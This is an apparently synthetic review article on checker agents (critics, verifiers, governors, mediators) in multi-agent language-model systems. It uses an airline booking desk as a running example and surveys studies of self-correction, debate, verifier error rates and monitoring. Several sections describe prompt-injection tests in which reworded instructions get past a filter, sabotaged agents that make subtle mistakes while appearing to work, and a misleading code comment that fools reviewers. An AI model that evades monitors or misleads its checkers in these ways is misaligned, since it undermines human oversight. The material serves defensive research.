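# Critic, verifier, governor and mediator agents in multi-agent language-model systems

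## Teams of language-model agents and why they are given checkers

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model runs in a loop and takes actions. Several agents that work on a shared task or act in a shared environment form a multi-agent system, or *collective*. Developers have built collectives that write software, solve mathematics problems and deal with customers, and many of these include agents that check or regulate the others. The agents and programs that do this form the *checking layer*. It can contain critics, which comment on work; verifiers, which accept or reject it; governors, which hold rules for the whole collective; and mediators, which settle matters between agents. Developers usually add checkers because they expect them to reduce mistakes and harm.

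### Agents, tool calls and a booking desk

The model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it, for example to look up a certain reservation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software around it, and treats a tool call as a proposal. The harness validates the call, runs or refuses it, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A checker can therefore intervene after the model proposes an action and before anything outside the agent changes.

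*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at a simulated airline booking desk, with a second language model playing the customer. The desk has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, six tools that alter the database (book, cancel, change flights and so on) and seven that do not. Its written policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. Holders of basic economy tickets cannot change flights. Holders of other tickets can, as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The software behind the tools does not enforce these flight-change rules, so a forbidden change goes through if the agent requests it. The policy includes a warning about this. In one sample case, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a different flight, and the right response is to refuse and offer to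 cancel and rebook.

Yao and colleagues tested one agent at a time. The same job could be split among three: an intake agent talks to the customer, a booking agent reads and alters reservations, and a refunds agent handles payments. These are the *workers*, the agents whose output or actions a checker checks. The division is fairly realistic. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations, mentions customer-service departments with separate agents for triage, troubleshooting and escalation. People disagree about whether such a team should be called a "multi-agent system", which is an older term. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) reports the worry that many of these teams lack the autonomy and social interaction that researchers in that field consider essential.

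Yao and colleagues score the booking test by comparing the final database with the single correct end state and checking that the replies to the customer contain the required information. They acknowledge that an agent gets full marks even if it breaks the policy by making the right change without waiting for the customer to agree. *Safe success*, which means reaching the goal without breaking any of the rules in force, is a stricter measure.

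### How collectives fail

Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a group. In one of their examples, a supply chain's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent trusts the figure and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. Similarly, if the intake agent at the booking desk records a basic economy ticket as economy, the booking agent will change the flight and the refunds agent will charge the fare difference, and both will have acted correctly on the information they received.

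*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of such failures, classified by a taxonomy called MAST. Six experts first read 150 traces, each the full record of one run, from five frameworks for building collectives. They each spent more than 20 hours reading without a fixed list of failures, and wrote down what went wrong until new traces stopped yielding new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled batches of five traces, argued over the differences and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, using a prompt that contained the definitions and some human-labelled examples.

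The result is fourteen failure modes in three groups. The published percentages add up to 100, so they are best read as shares of all labelled failures, not as the share of runs in which a failure occurred.

| Group | Failure modes and their share of labelled failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% | 44.2% |
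| Misalignment between agents | Action that does not match the stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; guessing instead of asking 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.4% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

Missing and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of failures, but the share that a checker would fix may be higher or lower. A good checker might also catch a disobeyed specification or a wrong guess, which MAST puts in other categories. However, incorrect verification is slightly more common than missing verification, and adding another check of the same quality doesn't fix it. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, which passed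 review because the code compiled, even though it did not follow the rules of chess. Verification failures also occur in runs that succeed, so the label identifies a weakness but doesn't establish why a given run failed.

Cemri and colleagues then added checking to two systems, with mixed results. In a mathematics team, they introduced a verifier that alone could end the discussion. On 200 problems, accuracy with GPT-4o rose significantly, from 84.25% to 88.83%, but the rise with GPT-4, from 84.75% to 85.5%, was within chance. A rewritten prompt that told the original agents to verify their own work did at least as well, reaching 89.75% with GPT-4 and 89.0% with GPT-4o, so the gain did not depend on having a separate checker. In ChatDev, they changed the workflow so that work continued until a senior agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. Success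 on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, which was the largest gain in the study but amounted to only five more tasks.

The study's models date from 2023 to early 2025, so its failure rates (41% to 86.7%, depending on system and benchmark) should not be taken as current. The broad categories may stay valid for longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy drawn from 3,211 failed runs. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category, though finding rare failures took thousands. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, an agent or program that directs the rest. MAST therefore misses the further ways in which agents fail when they serve different principals and hold private information. Its model-assigned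 labels also call for some caution, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

### Four kinds of checker

At the booking desk, a critic might read the booking agent's plan and comment that the ticket looks like basic economy. The booking agent could act on the comment or ignore it. A verifier would check the proposed flight change against the policy and either accept it or block it. A governor would enforce the policy across the whole desk and could suspend the booking agent's access after repeated violations. A mediator would help resolve disagreements between the refunds agent and the booking agent about what a customer is owed, or act on behalf of agents that delegate a decision to it.

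| Role | What it sees | When it acts | Its power | Its standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A draft, plan or run in progress | While the worker can still revise | Comments and warns; the worker makes any change | Often loose: general quality, or likely mistakes |
| Verifier | One piece of work or one proposed action, with the evidence for it | At a gate, before the work moves on | Accepts or rejects | Stated in advance: a test, a rule, a checklist |
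| Governor | The conduct of many agents, often over time | Before an action, or after it as a penalty | Permits, forbids or penalises | Standing rules for the collective |
| Mediator | The positions or interests of several agents | When agents conflict, or delegate to it | Proposes a settlement, or acts for those that delegate | Terms the parties can accept, or their joint benefit |

One component can perform more than one of the functions in the table. For example, a program at the booking desk might reject a flight change because the ticket is basic economy, and send back the reason with a suggestion to offer cancellation. The rejection makes it a verifier, and the suggestion makes it a critic. If it also counts violations and cuts off an agent after the third, it is a governor as well.

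Published systems mix the roles in the same way, and the names they give agents don't reliably indicate what the agents do. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the "critic" inspects the live application, writes a critique and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is "incorrect", it also writes a corrected step, which the worker is instructed to run next, so this critic has more power than most verifiers. The "critic committee" in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) is a verifier by the definitions above, because it votes on whether a simulation job may go ahead, and a subtask that keeps drawing objections counts as failed once the retries run out. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) uses "verifier" only for an agent that evaluates passively, and "refiner" for a separate agent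 that alters other agents' output.

The names governor and mediator are rarer. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) presents a verifier as a governance tool. The verifier takes a list of yes/no questions about an agent's output and answers each with yes, no or not applicable. Guo and colleagues place tests, permission gates and rollback in a single "verification and governance layer". *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes settling conflicts between agents among the duties of a "leader". It is safer to compare results by what each component can see and do than by its name.

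### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A *miss* is a fault that a checker passes, and a *false alarm* is sound work that it flags. The model that labelled the MAST traces is a checker of sorts, and Cemri and colleagues compared its labels with those of their human experts. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked and missed the other 23%. Of the failures it flagged, 83% were real. Its overall accuracy was 94%. If all three figures describe the same pool of labels, they imply that the model raised a false alarm in about 3% of the cases where the experts saw no failure of a given kind.

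The effect of a 3% false-alarm rate depends on how rare faults are. Suppose one flight change in a hundred breaks a rule, and a checker with these same rates reviews 10,000 changes. It catches 77 of the 100 bad ones and flags 297 of the 9,900 good ones, so roughly four flags in five are wrong. If every flag blocks a customer, the checker may well cost the airline more than it saves.

Many checkers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses, usually at the price of more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without committing to a threshold. It is the chance that a checker gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random sound one, with ties counting half:

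AUROC = P(score of faulty case > score of sound case) + ½ P(equal scores)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose a checker gives two forbidden flight changes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three permitted ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The forbidden change scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a forbidden and a permitted change, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would give one miss and one false alarm, while 0.35 would give one false alarm and no misses. AUROC does not depend on how rare faults are, so it is useful for comparing checkers but not enough for deciding whether to deploy one.

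### The argument for self-checking

Detection is only part of the case for a checking layer. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The checker recognises faults in what the workers produce or do.
2. Recognising a fault leads to a better outcome than leaving the work alone would have.
3. The checker's errors are not the workers' errors, so it does not miss what they miss.
4. The checking layer does not itself break.
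5. The standard it applies is what safety or ethics requires.

If all five premises hold, a team with a checking layer is safer, or more ethical, than the same team without one. The premises can also hold partially. For example, a verifier that catches half of the forbidden flight changes and seldom blocks a good one is worth having if the other premises hold reasonably well.

AUROC and the counts of misses and false alarms measure only premise 1. Premise 2 is about what happens after the checker flags a fault. When a verifier rejects the flight change, the booking agent might explain the rule to the customer, or it might cancel the ticket without asking, which is worse than the original fault. Premise 3 is separate from premise 1 because a checker can do well on a test full of other systems' mistakes and still miss most of the mistakes its own workers make. For example, a verifier that runs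 on the same model as the intake agent may misread the same fare code. Reid and colleagues treat shared weaknesses of this kind, and agents' tendency to reinforce one another's errors, as two of the main ways collectives fail.

Premise 4 covers the checker as a system component that can fail. If the verifier times out, the desk must either let the flight change through (*fail-open*) or block it (*fail-closed*), and an attacker may try to cause whichever outcome he wants.

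Premise 5 can fail even when everything else works. Under the airline policy, basic economy customers cannot change flights, but they can pay to move to another cabin. A worker could upgrade the ticket to economy and then change the flight. The written rules seem to permit both steps, so a verifier that applies them faithfully would accept both. If the airline meant to keep basic economy customers on their original flights, the rule is flawed, and a more accurate verifier would not find the flaw.

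## Critics, who comment on the work

Because a critic can only comment, it helps only if its comments are right and the worker responds to them well.

### The loop of draft, critique and revision

In the simplest version, one model answers the task, is told to reread its answer and critique any faults, and then answers again with the critique in its context. The critique and revision can repeat for a fixed number of rounds, until the model finds no more problems, or until an outside check succeeds. At the booking desk, the first answer might be a plan to move a customer to a later flight. In its critique, the model might note that nobody has looked up the ticket type, and it would then add that step to the plan.

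Researchers use the term *self-correction* for a model criticising its own draft. The critique can instead come from a second agent, which has its own instructions and sometimes runs on a different model. In *debate*, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, so every agent is both worker and critic.

Whoever writes the critique, accuracy changes only when a revision turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong drafts that the revision fixes, and the *disruption rate* is the share of right drafts that it ruins. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the net effect, where *a* is the accuracy of the first drafts:

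change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × disruption rate

A worker that is right 90% of the time produces nine good drafts for every bad one, so accuracy rises only if its critic fixes bad drafts at more than nine times the rate at which it ruins good ones. In Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers, ruined 19.1% of its right ones, and gained 25.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points, even though it also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and ruined only 5.4% of its right ones.

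### Whether a model can correct its own draft

Two methods published in 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own output over several rounds. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed a task writes a note about what went wrong and tries again. Both papers reported large gains.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced many of these gains to how the experiments were run. The Reflexion experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so correct drafts were never changed and the disruption rate was zero by design. With this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the decision to keep or change an answer was left to the model, accuracy instead fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and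 then to 89.0%.

A different problem with Self-Refine was that its feedback prompt described the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the missing instructions into the first prompt on one constrained writing task, the first drafts scored 81.8, compared with the 67.0 that Self-Refine had reported after revision. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. Zhang's large gain for Llama-3.1-8B may have a similar cause. The starting score of 17.4% is very low for that model on school arithmetic, so the first prompt may have held it back.

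Later tests have had more mixed results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found a significant gain on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. The largest gains came on a logic task that requires finding true/false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. On that task, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors and spoiled a right answer in at most 2.1% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

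The benefit shrank on tasks that are harder to check. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and made 9.3% wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points. In a word game where the model gives clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared the revised answer only with the first one. They did not test whether the two or three model calls needed for revision would have raised scores more if used for independent attempts.

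Several other studies also found that models can make their answers worse by revising them. In Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal-inference benchmark. Zhang also tried five different revision instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the drop was smallest with the neutral instruction and larger with those that pushed the model harder to change its answer. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, reports that self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233 across five models that do not reason at length before answering. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the model had identified a problem that did not exist.

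Finding a fault and fixing it are also separate skills. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) reports that, on exam questions with images, models noticed errors in 52.9% of cases on average but corrected only 8% of those they noticed. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains from self-correction methods, especially on complex reasoning.

Current models can correct their own reasoning fairly reliably when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. On other tasks, self-correction helps little and sometimes makes answers worse. Better models have less to gain because they have fewer wrong drafts to fix, and their remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's (2026) finding that weaker models correct a higher share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

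### A second agent as critic

Part of the difficulty comes from the model treating the draft as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own half-written reply, then let the model continue. Moving the error into the model's reply cut its chance of reaching the right answer by an average of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and by 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix these errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Tsui attributes the gap to ordinary fine-tuning data, which contains almost no examples of writers correcting themselves midway. The data used to train reasoning models contains many, so the gap may be smaller in those models.

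Most of Tsui's errors were planted, which weakens the argument for a separate critic. When he took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a larger difference for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, which judged flawed reasoning correctly 44.1% of the time when it came from another model and 17.3% of the time when it was its own. However, these were different pieces of reasoning, and a model has by definition already accepted its own mistakes once, so they would probably be harder for it to spot even if they were presented as someone else's.

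*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares self-review with review by another model in a pipeline where the reviewer can send an answer back to the worker. Self-review found more errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers and produced no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from another model family found fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, while self-review needed 6.6. A critic that recognises faults accurately can still lower the success rate.

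The pipeline also shows that a worker can limit the harm from a bad critic by keeping its answer. Self-review rejected 18 correct answers. The worker kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed its answer after every false rejection, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

A second agent usually differs from the worker in several ways at once. It receives the draft as someone else's work, it may not see the conversation that led to the draft, and it may run on a different model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that seeing the conversation impairs review, and recommends reviewing work in a fresh session. That would be cheaper than using a second model, although a critic built on the worker's own model may miss the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewers in the same conversation, in a fresh one and on a different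 model. It gives each arrangement the same number of review calls, but not the same amount of computation.

### What outside evidence adds

A critic that only rereads the draft has the same information as the worker. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that its critique then works like extra prompt text, which may move the model away from a good answer as easily as from a bad one. A test result or a retrieved document can give the critic information that the worker did not have. At the booking desk, a critic that only rereads the intake agent's note can judge whether "economy" sounds plausible, but it has to look up the reservation to see that the ticket is basic economy.

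Models often cite web addresses that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which models use a tool to check whether links are live and can then revise. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links, while the smaller GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5% in the same pipeline. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already marked as dead, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Evidence makes the critique more accurate, but the worker still has to use it. The tool also checks only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim that cites it.

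Evidence also helps groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate of debating teams from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. This was by far the largest effect of any design choice in the study. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The agents could also use the documents for their first answers, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to criticism.

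### Debate compared with voting

Debate uses many model calls, so a fair test has to compare it with another method that uses as many. The usual alternative is *self-consistency*, which takes the most common of several independent answers from the same model. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran both on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with a version of GPT-3.5. Three agents each gave a first answer and then debated for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem.

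| Responses per problem | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (first answers only) | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (after one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (after two rounds) | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped. But it did worse than voting at both six and nine responses, and the second round of debate brought no improvement. The comparison if anything favored debate, because debaters have to read one another's answers, so each of their responses takes more compute. The model dates from 2023, so the gap may be a different size with current models.

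The gap likely arises because voting works best when answers are independent, and a persuasive mistake can spread once agents read each other's answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tracks how the majority answer changed between the first and last rounds of debates among open-weight models. In 61.3% of the debates, the first-round majority was wrong, and about a third of these recovered. Of the debates that began with a right majority, about 9% ended with a wrong one. The final majority was therefore right much more often than the first-round majority, but the study does not compare debate with a larger vote that uses the same amount of compute.

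These averages combine subjects with very different results. Debate corrected the most answers on medical questions. On questions of moral judgement, it changed 3.25% of answers from wrong to right and 12.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. A correct minority was also more likely to give in than to persuade the others. It changed the group's answer in 5.8% of all debates and failed to in 13.5%.

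The study also annotated 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and kept a wrong framing of the question in 60%, compared with 8%. The difference in framing is less informative than it looks, because a debate that keeps a wrong framing is unlikely to reach the right answer.

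### Teams with a faulty member

Critics may be more useful when one worker is much worse than the rest. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by sabotaging one agent at a time in six multi-agent systems, using two methods. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent makes subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines of every message. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

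The damage depended on how the agents were connected. Teams that passed work down a line lost 23.7 points on average, teams of equals that talked back and forth lost 10.5, and teams with a leader above several communicating agents lost 5.5. Huang, Zhou and colleagues say the leader helps because it sees several versions of an answer and can pick a sound one.

They then added two kinds of checking to the two weaker structures. The Challenger is a passage in every agent's instructions that tells it to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, looks for errors and corrects them. The Inspector has more power than a critic, because it changes the work itself. These are the results for a team consisting of an analyst, a coder and a tester on 164 programming problems:

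| Condition | No checking | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder's instructions rewritten | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted in coder's messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

According to the study's abstract, the two checks recover up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. That figure comes from the second row, where sabotage lowered the team's score by 32.9 points and the two checks together restored 31.7 of them. It is therefore the best case for one team on one task, and it measures how much lost performance was recovered rather than individual errors.

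The first row shows that without sabotage, the team failed on 23.8% of the problems, and adding both checks reduced this only to 23.2%, a difference of one problem out of 164. The checks fixed almost none of the team's ordinary failures, although they undid nearly all of the planted damage. Some of those problems may have been too hard for the model, but the contrast resembles Tsui's and suggests that experiments with planted errors overstate how much a critic will help a team with no saboteur.

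In the sabotage experiments, planted errors occasionally improved a team's work, because an obvious mistake made another agent ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older, unnoticed bug. But a code comment claiming that the bug "had been corrected" was enough to make agents in all six systems accept faulty code. Agents that read a worker's explanation more carefully than its work are poor critics when the worker is trying to mislead them.

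### Critics that hold a veto

The worker's freedom to ignore a critic is a weakness when the critic is right. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis that removes this freedom. A planning agent writes a plan with criteria for accepting the result, and the user approves it before any work starts. Other agents then write and run code. Critics, which run on models from different providers than the writers, compare the code, charts and final output with the criteria. Any critic can reject work in its own area and send it back for another attempt, and after repeated rejections the system turns to the user. In one job, the code critic noticed that a set of healthcare invoices had come through without invoice numbers, and the writers needed four attempts to extract the numbers.

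Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions in which customers used their system. In 130 the work passed at the first attempt, in 351 the critics objected and later approved a revised version, and in 41 the user rejected the result. The researchers describe this as cutting an error rate of 75% to 7.9%. But the 75% is the share of sessions in which the critics intervened, and nobody checked how often the work they rejected was wrong. If a critic rejects sound code and approves the next version, the session counts as a corrected error. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure such false alarms. Retries accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid in the sessions that needed them.

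The researchers also compared the multi-agent system with a single agent on one task, finding a $40 discrepancy in a set of accounts. The single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the multi-agent system in 18 of 20. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14), and the two also differed in how they planned and handled data. The researchers asked the single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had the right answer, and it abandoned that answer in three.

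A critic with a veto is also a verifier, like the booking-desk program that rejects a flight change and suggests an alternative. The veto matters most when the critic is wrong. In the pipeline with self-review, the worker kept its correct answer after 15 of 18 false rejections. A veto would have blocked those 15 answers, forcing the worker to change them until the critic approved or pass the cases to a human. But a veto also makes a correct objection harder to ignore, so it is worth having when false alarms are rare and the standard is clear enough for the worker to know how to meet it.

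## Verifiers, who accept or reject it

A verifier controls whether work goes forward, so a miss lets faulty work through and a false alarm blocks sound work. How often each error happens depends on what the verifier bases its verdict on, where it sits in the system and how common faults are.

### What a verdict rests on

| Basis | Example at the booking desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and type checks | Run new refund code on past cases with known answers; confirm that a date field holds a date | Covers only the properties that someone wrote a check for |
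| Programmed rules | Look up the ticket and refuse a flight change if it is basic economy | Someone must be able to state the rule exactly |
| Provenance checks | Confirm that the reservation number in a refund request came from an earlier database lookup | A genuine value can still be the wrong one |
| Trained classifiers | Score each message for signs of fraud, after training on labelled examples | Can fail on cases unlike the training examples |
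| Prompted language models | Read the policy and the conversation, and judge whether the customer agreed to the change | The verdict can vary between runs, and persuasive wording can sway it |

Tests, programmed rules and provenance checks are usually ordinary software. They always give the same verdict for the same input, and an agent can't change it by arguing. They are the best choice where they apply, as with the ban on changing basic economy flights. But the airline's policy also requires an explicit yes from the customer, and customers can agree in many ways, so that rule needs a verifier that can interpret the customer's words.

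*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) compared small classifiers with prompted language models on 921 tool calls, about half of them malicious. Each verifier saw the agent's task and the proposed call, and judged whether they were consistent. The classifiers, which had been trained for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, caught fewer than 10% of the malicious calls. Five prompted models caught 93.0% to 98.5%, but they also blocked 3.2% to 37.7% of the legitimate calls. Catch rates were mostly lower for malicious plugins, whose calls partly match the task because the plugins do the job they advertise as well as something harmful.

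These catch rates are probably optimistic, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the test cases and served as one of the five judges, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the judge. The classifiers might have done much better if they had been trained on tool calls. The difference in speed is more certain. The prompted models typically took between half a second and two seconds per call, while authenticating a message between agents and validating its format took less than 0.02 milliseconds.

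### Where the check sits

Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but the verifier has to judge the action without seeing its effects. Checking the final output lets the verifier see the finished work, which suits unreleased code or an unsent reply but is too late for a flight that the booking agent has already changed. Checking messages between agents can stop a mistake before another agent builds on it. At the booking desk, the verifier could compare the intake agent's note with the reservation before the booking agent reads "economy" and acts on it.

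Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with checks at several of these points. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks its user to approve risky commands. In auto mode, a language model called the transcript classifier decides instead. Before the agent reads web pages, files and other tool results, a separate probe scans them for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

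When the agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, the classifier checks the instructions before the agent sends them. This is necessary because the subagent receives the instructions where a user's message would normally be. A classifier that sees only the subagent's conversation will attribute them to the user, even if the main agent is asking for something the user never wanted. The classifier checks again when the subagent returns its results, in case the subagent has been hijacked by something it read. The first check can block the delegation, while the second only adds a warning.

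The transcript classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without tool results, the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the job number came from a real lookup or the agent made it up.

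### Checks on separate message channels

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put the same check at six points in a team where a planner divides up a question, workers answer the parts and another agent combines the answers. The check compares incoming text with examples of known attacks. Depending on how similar they are, it passes the text, shortens it or blocks it. A prompted language model then reviews the workers' remaining outputs. In the tests, attackers tried to make the team print a harmless marker. These are the success rates for three kinds of attack, without and with ChannelGuard, from 30 attempts each:

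| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's request | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Instruction in a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Instruction reworded to avoid the known phrases | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

ChannelGuard clearly helped the two smaller models resist attack instructions in the user's request, but the change for GPT-5 could have been due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on the user's request. Removing that check returned the attack success rate almost to its original level, and removing any of the others made little difference. Rewording the attack defeated the defence on all three models.

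Hossain and colleagues emphasise that ChannelGuard blocked all 30 attacks in tool results on each of five models. But without ChannelGuard, those attacks succeeded only twice in 30 attempts on Qwen and never on the other four models. The models or the cloud provider's filter were already stopping almost all of them. Hossain and colleagues argue that the check is still worth having because this protection may vanish when a developer changes models or providers. That is reasonable, but the number of blocked attacks doesn't measure how much safer the check made the team. Blocking 30 out of 30 attacks is also statistically compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%.

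Of the checks between agents, the one between planner and workers rarely blocked anything, and the one on the combined answers never did at its normal setting. The experiment therefore supports checking what enters a collective more than checking every message inside it. ChannelGuard did not change accuracy on 30 arithmetic problems, but these contain little that resembles an attack, so they are an easy test for false alarms.

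### Why most alarms can be wrong

At the booking desk, most flags on flight changes were wrong because forbidden changes were rare. The same happens if 100 of a collective's 10,000 actions are unsafe, and a verifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest: only 80 of its 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe actions caught and *f* the share of safe actions flagged:

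share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 1% of tool calls are attacks, only about 9% of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be right, based on its rates on the Chinese version of the test (98.2% of attacks caught, 9.7% of harmless calls wrongly flagged). Ge reports 22.7% for this judge, but the formula gives that figure for GPT-4o-mini, which runs in the cloud.

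Adding verifiers can improve or worsen the results, depending on how the system combines their verdicts. Suppose three verifiers each detect 80% of unsafe actions and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, and make their errors independently. If any of them can reject an action, an unsafe action gets through only when all three miss it, so detection rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. A safe action gets through only when all three pass it, so false alarms also rise, to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

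| Rule for rejecting | Unsafe actions caught, of 100 | Safe actions flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Any of three | 99 | 1,412 | 7% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| All three | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single verifier. Letting any verifier reject makes sense when a miss is so harmful that stopping one safe action in seven is acceptable. All of this assumes that verifiers err independently, and real panels gain less when their members make the same mistakes. Ge's results show a mild case. In one arrangement, GPT-4o-mini rechecked every call that a smaller model had flagged, and the system blocked a call only if both models rejected it. The pair wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate calls in Chinese, while independent errors would have produced about 1.1%.

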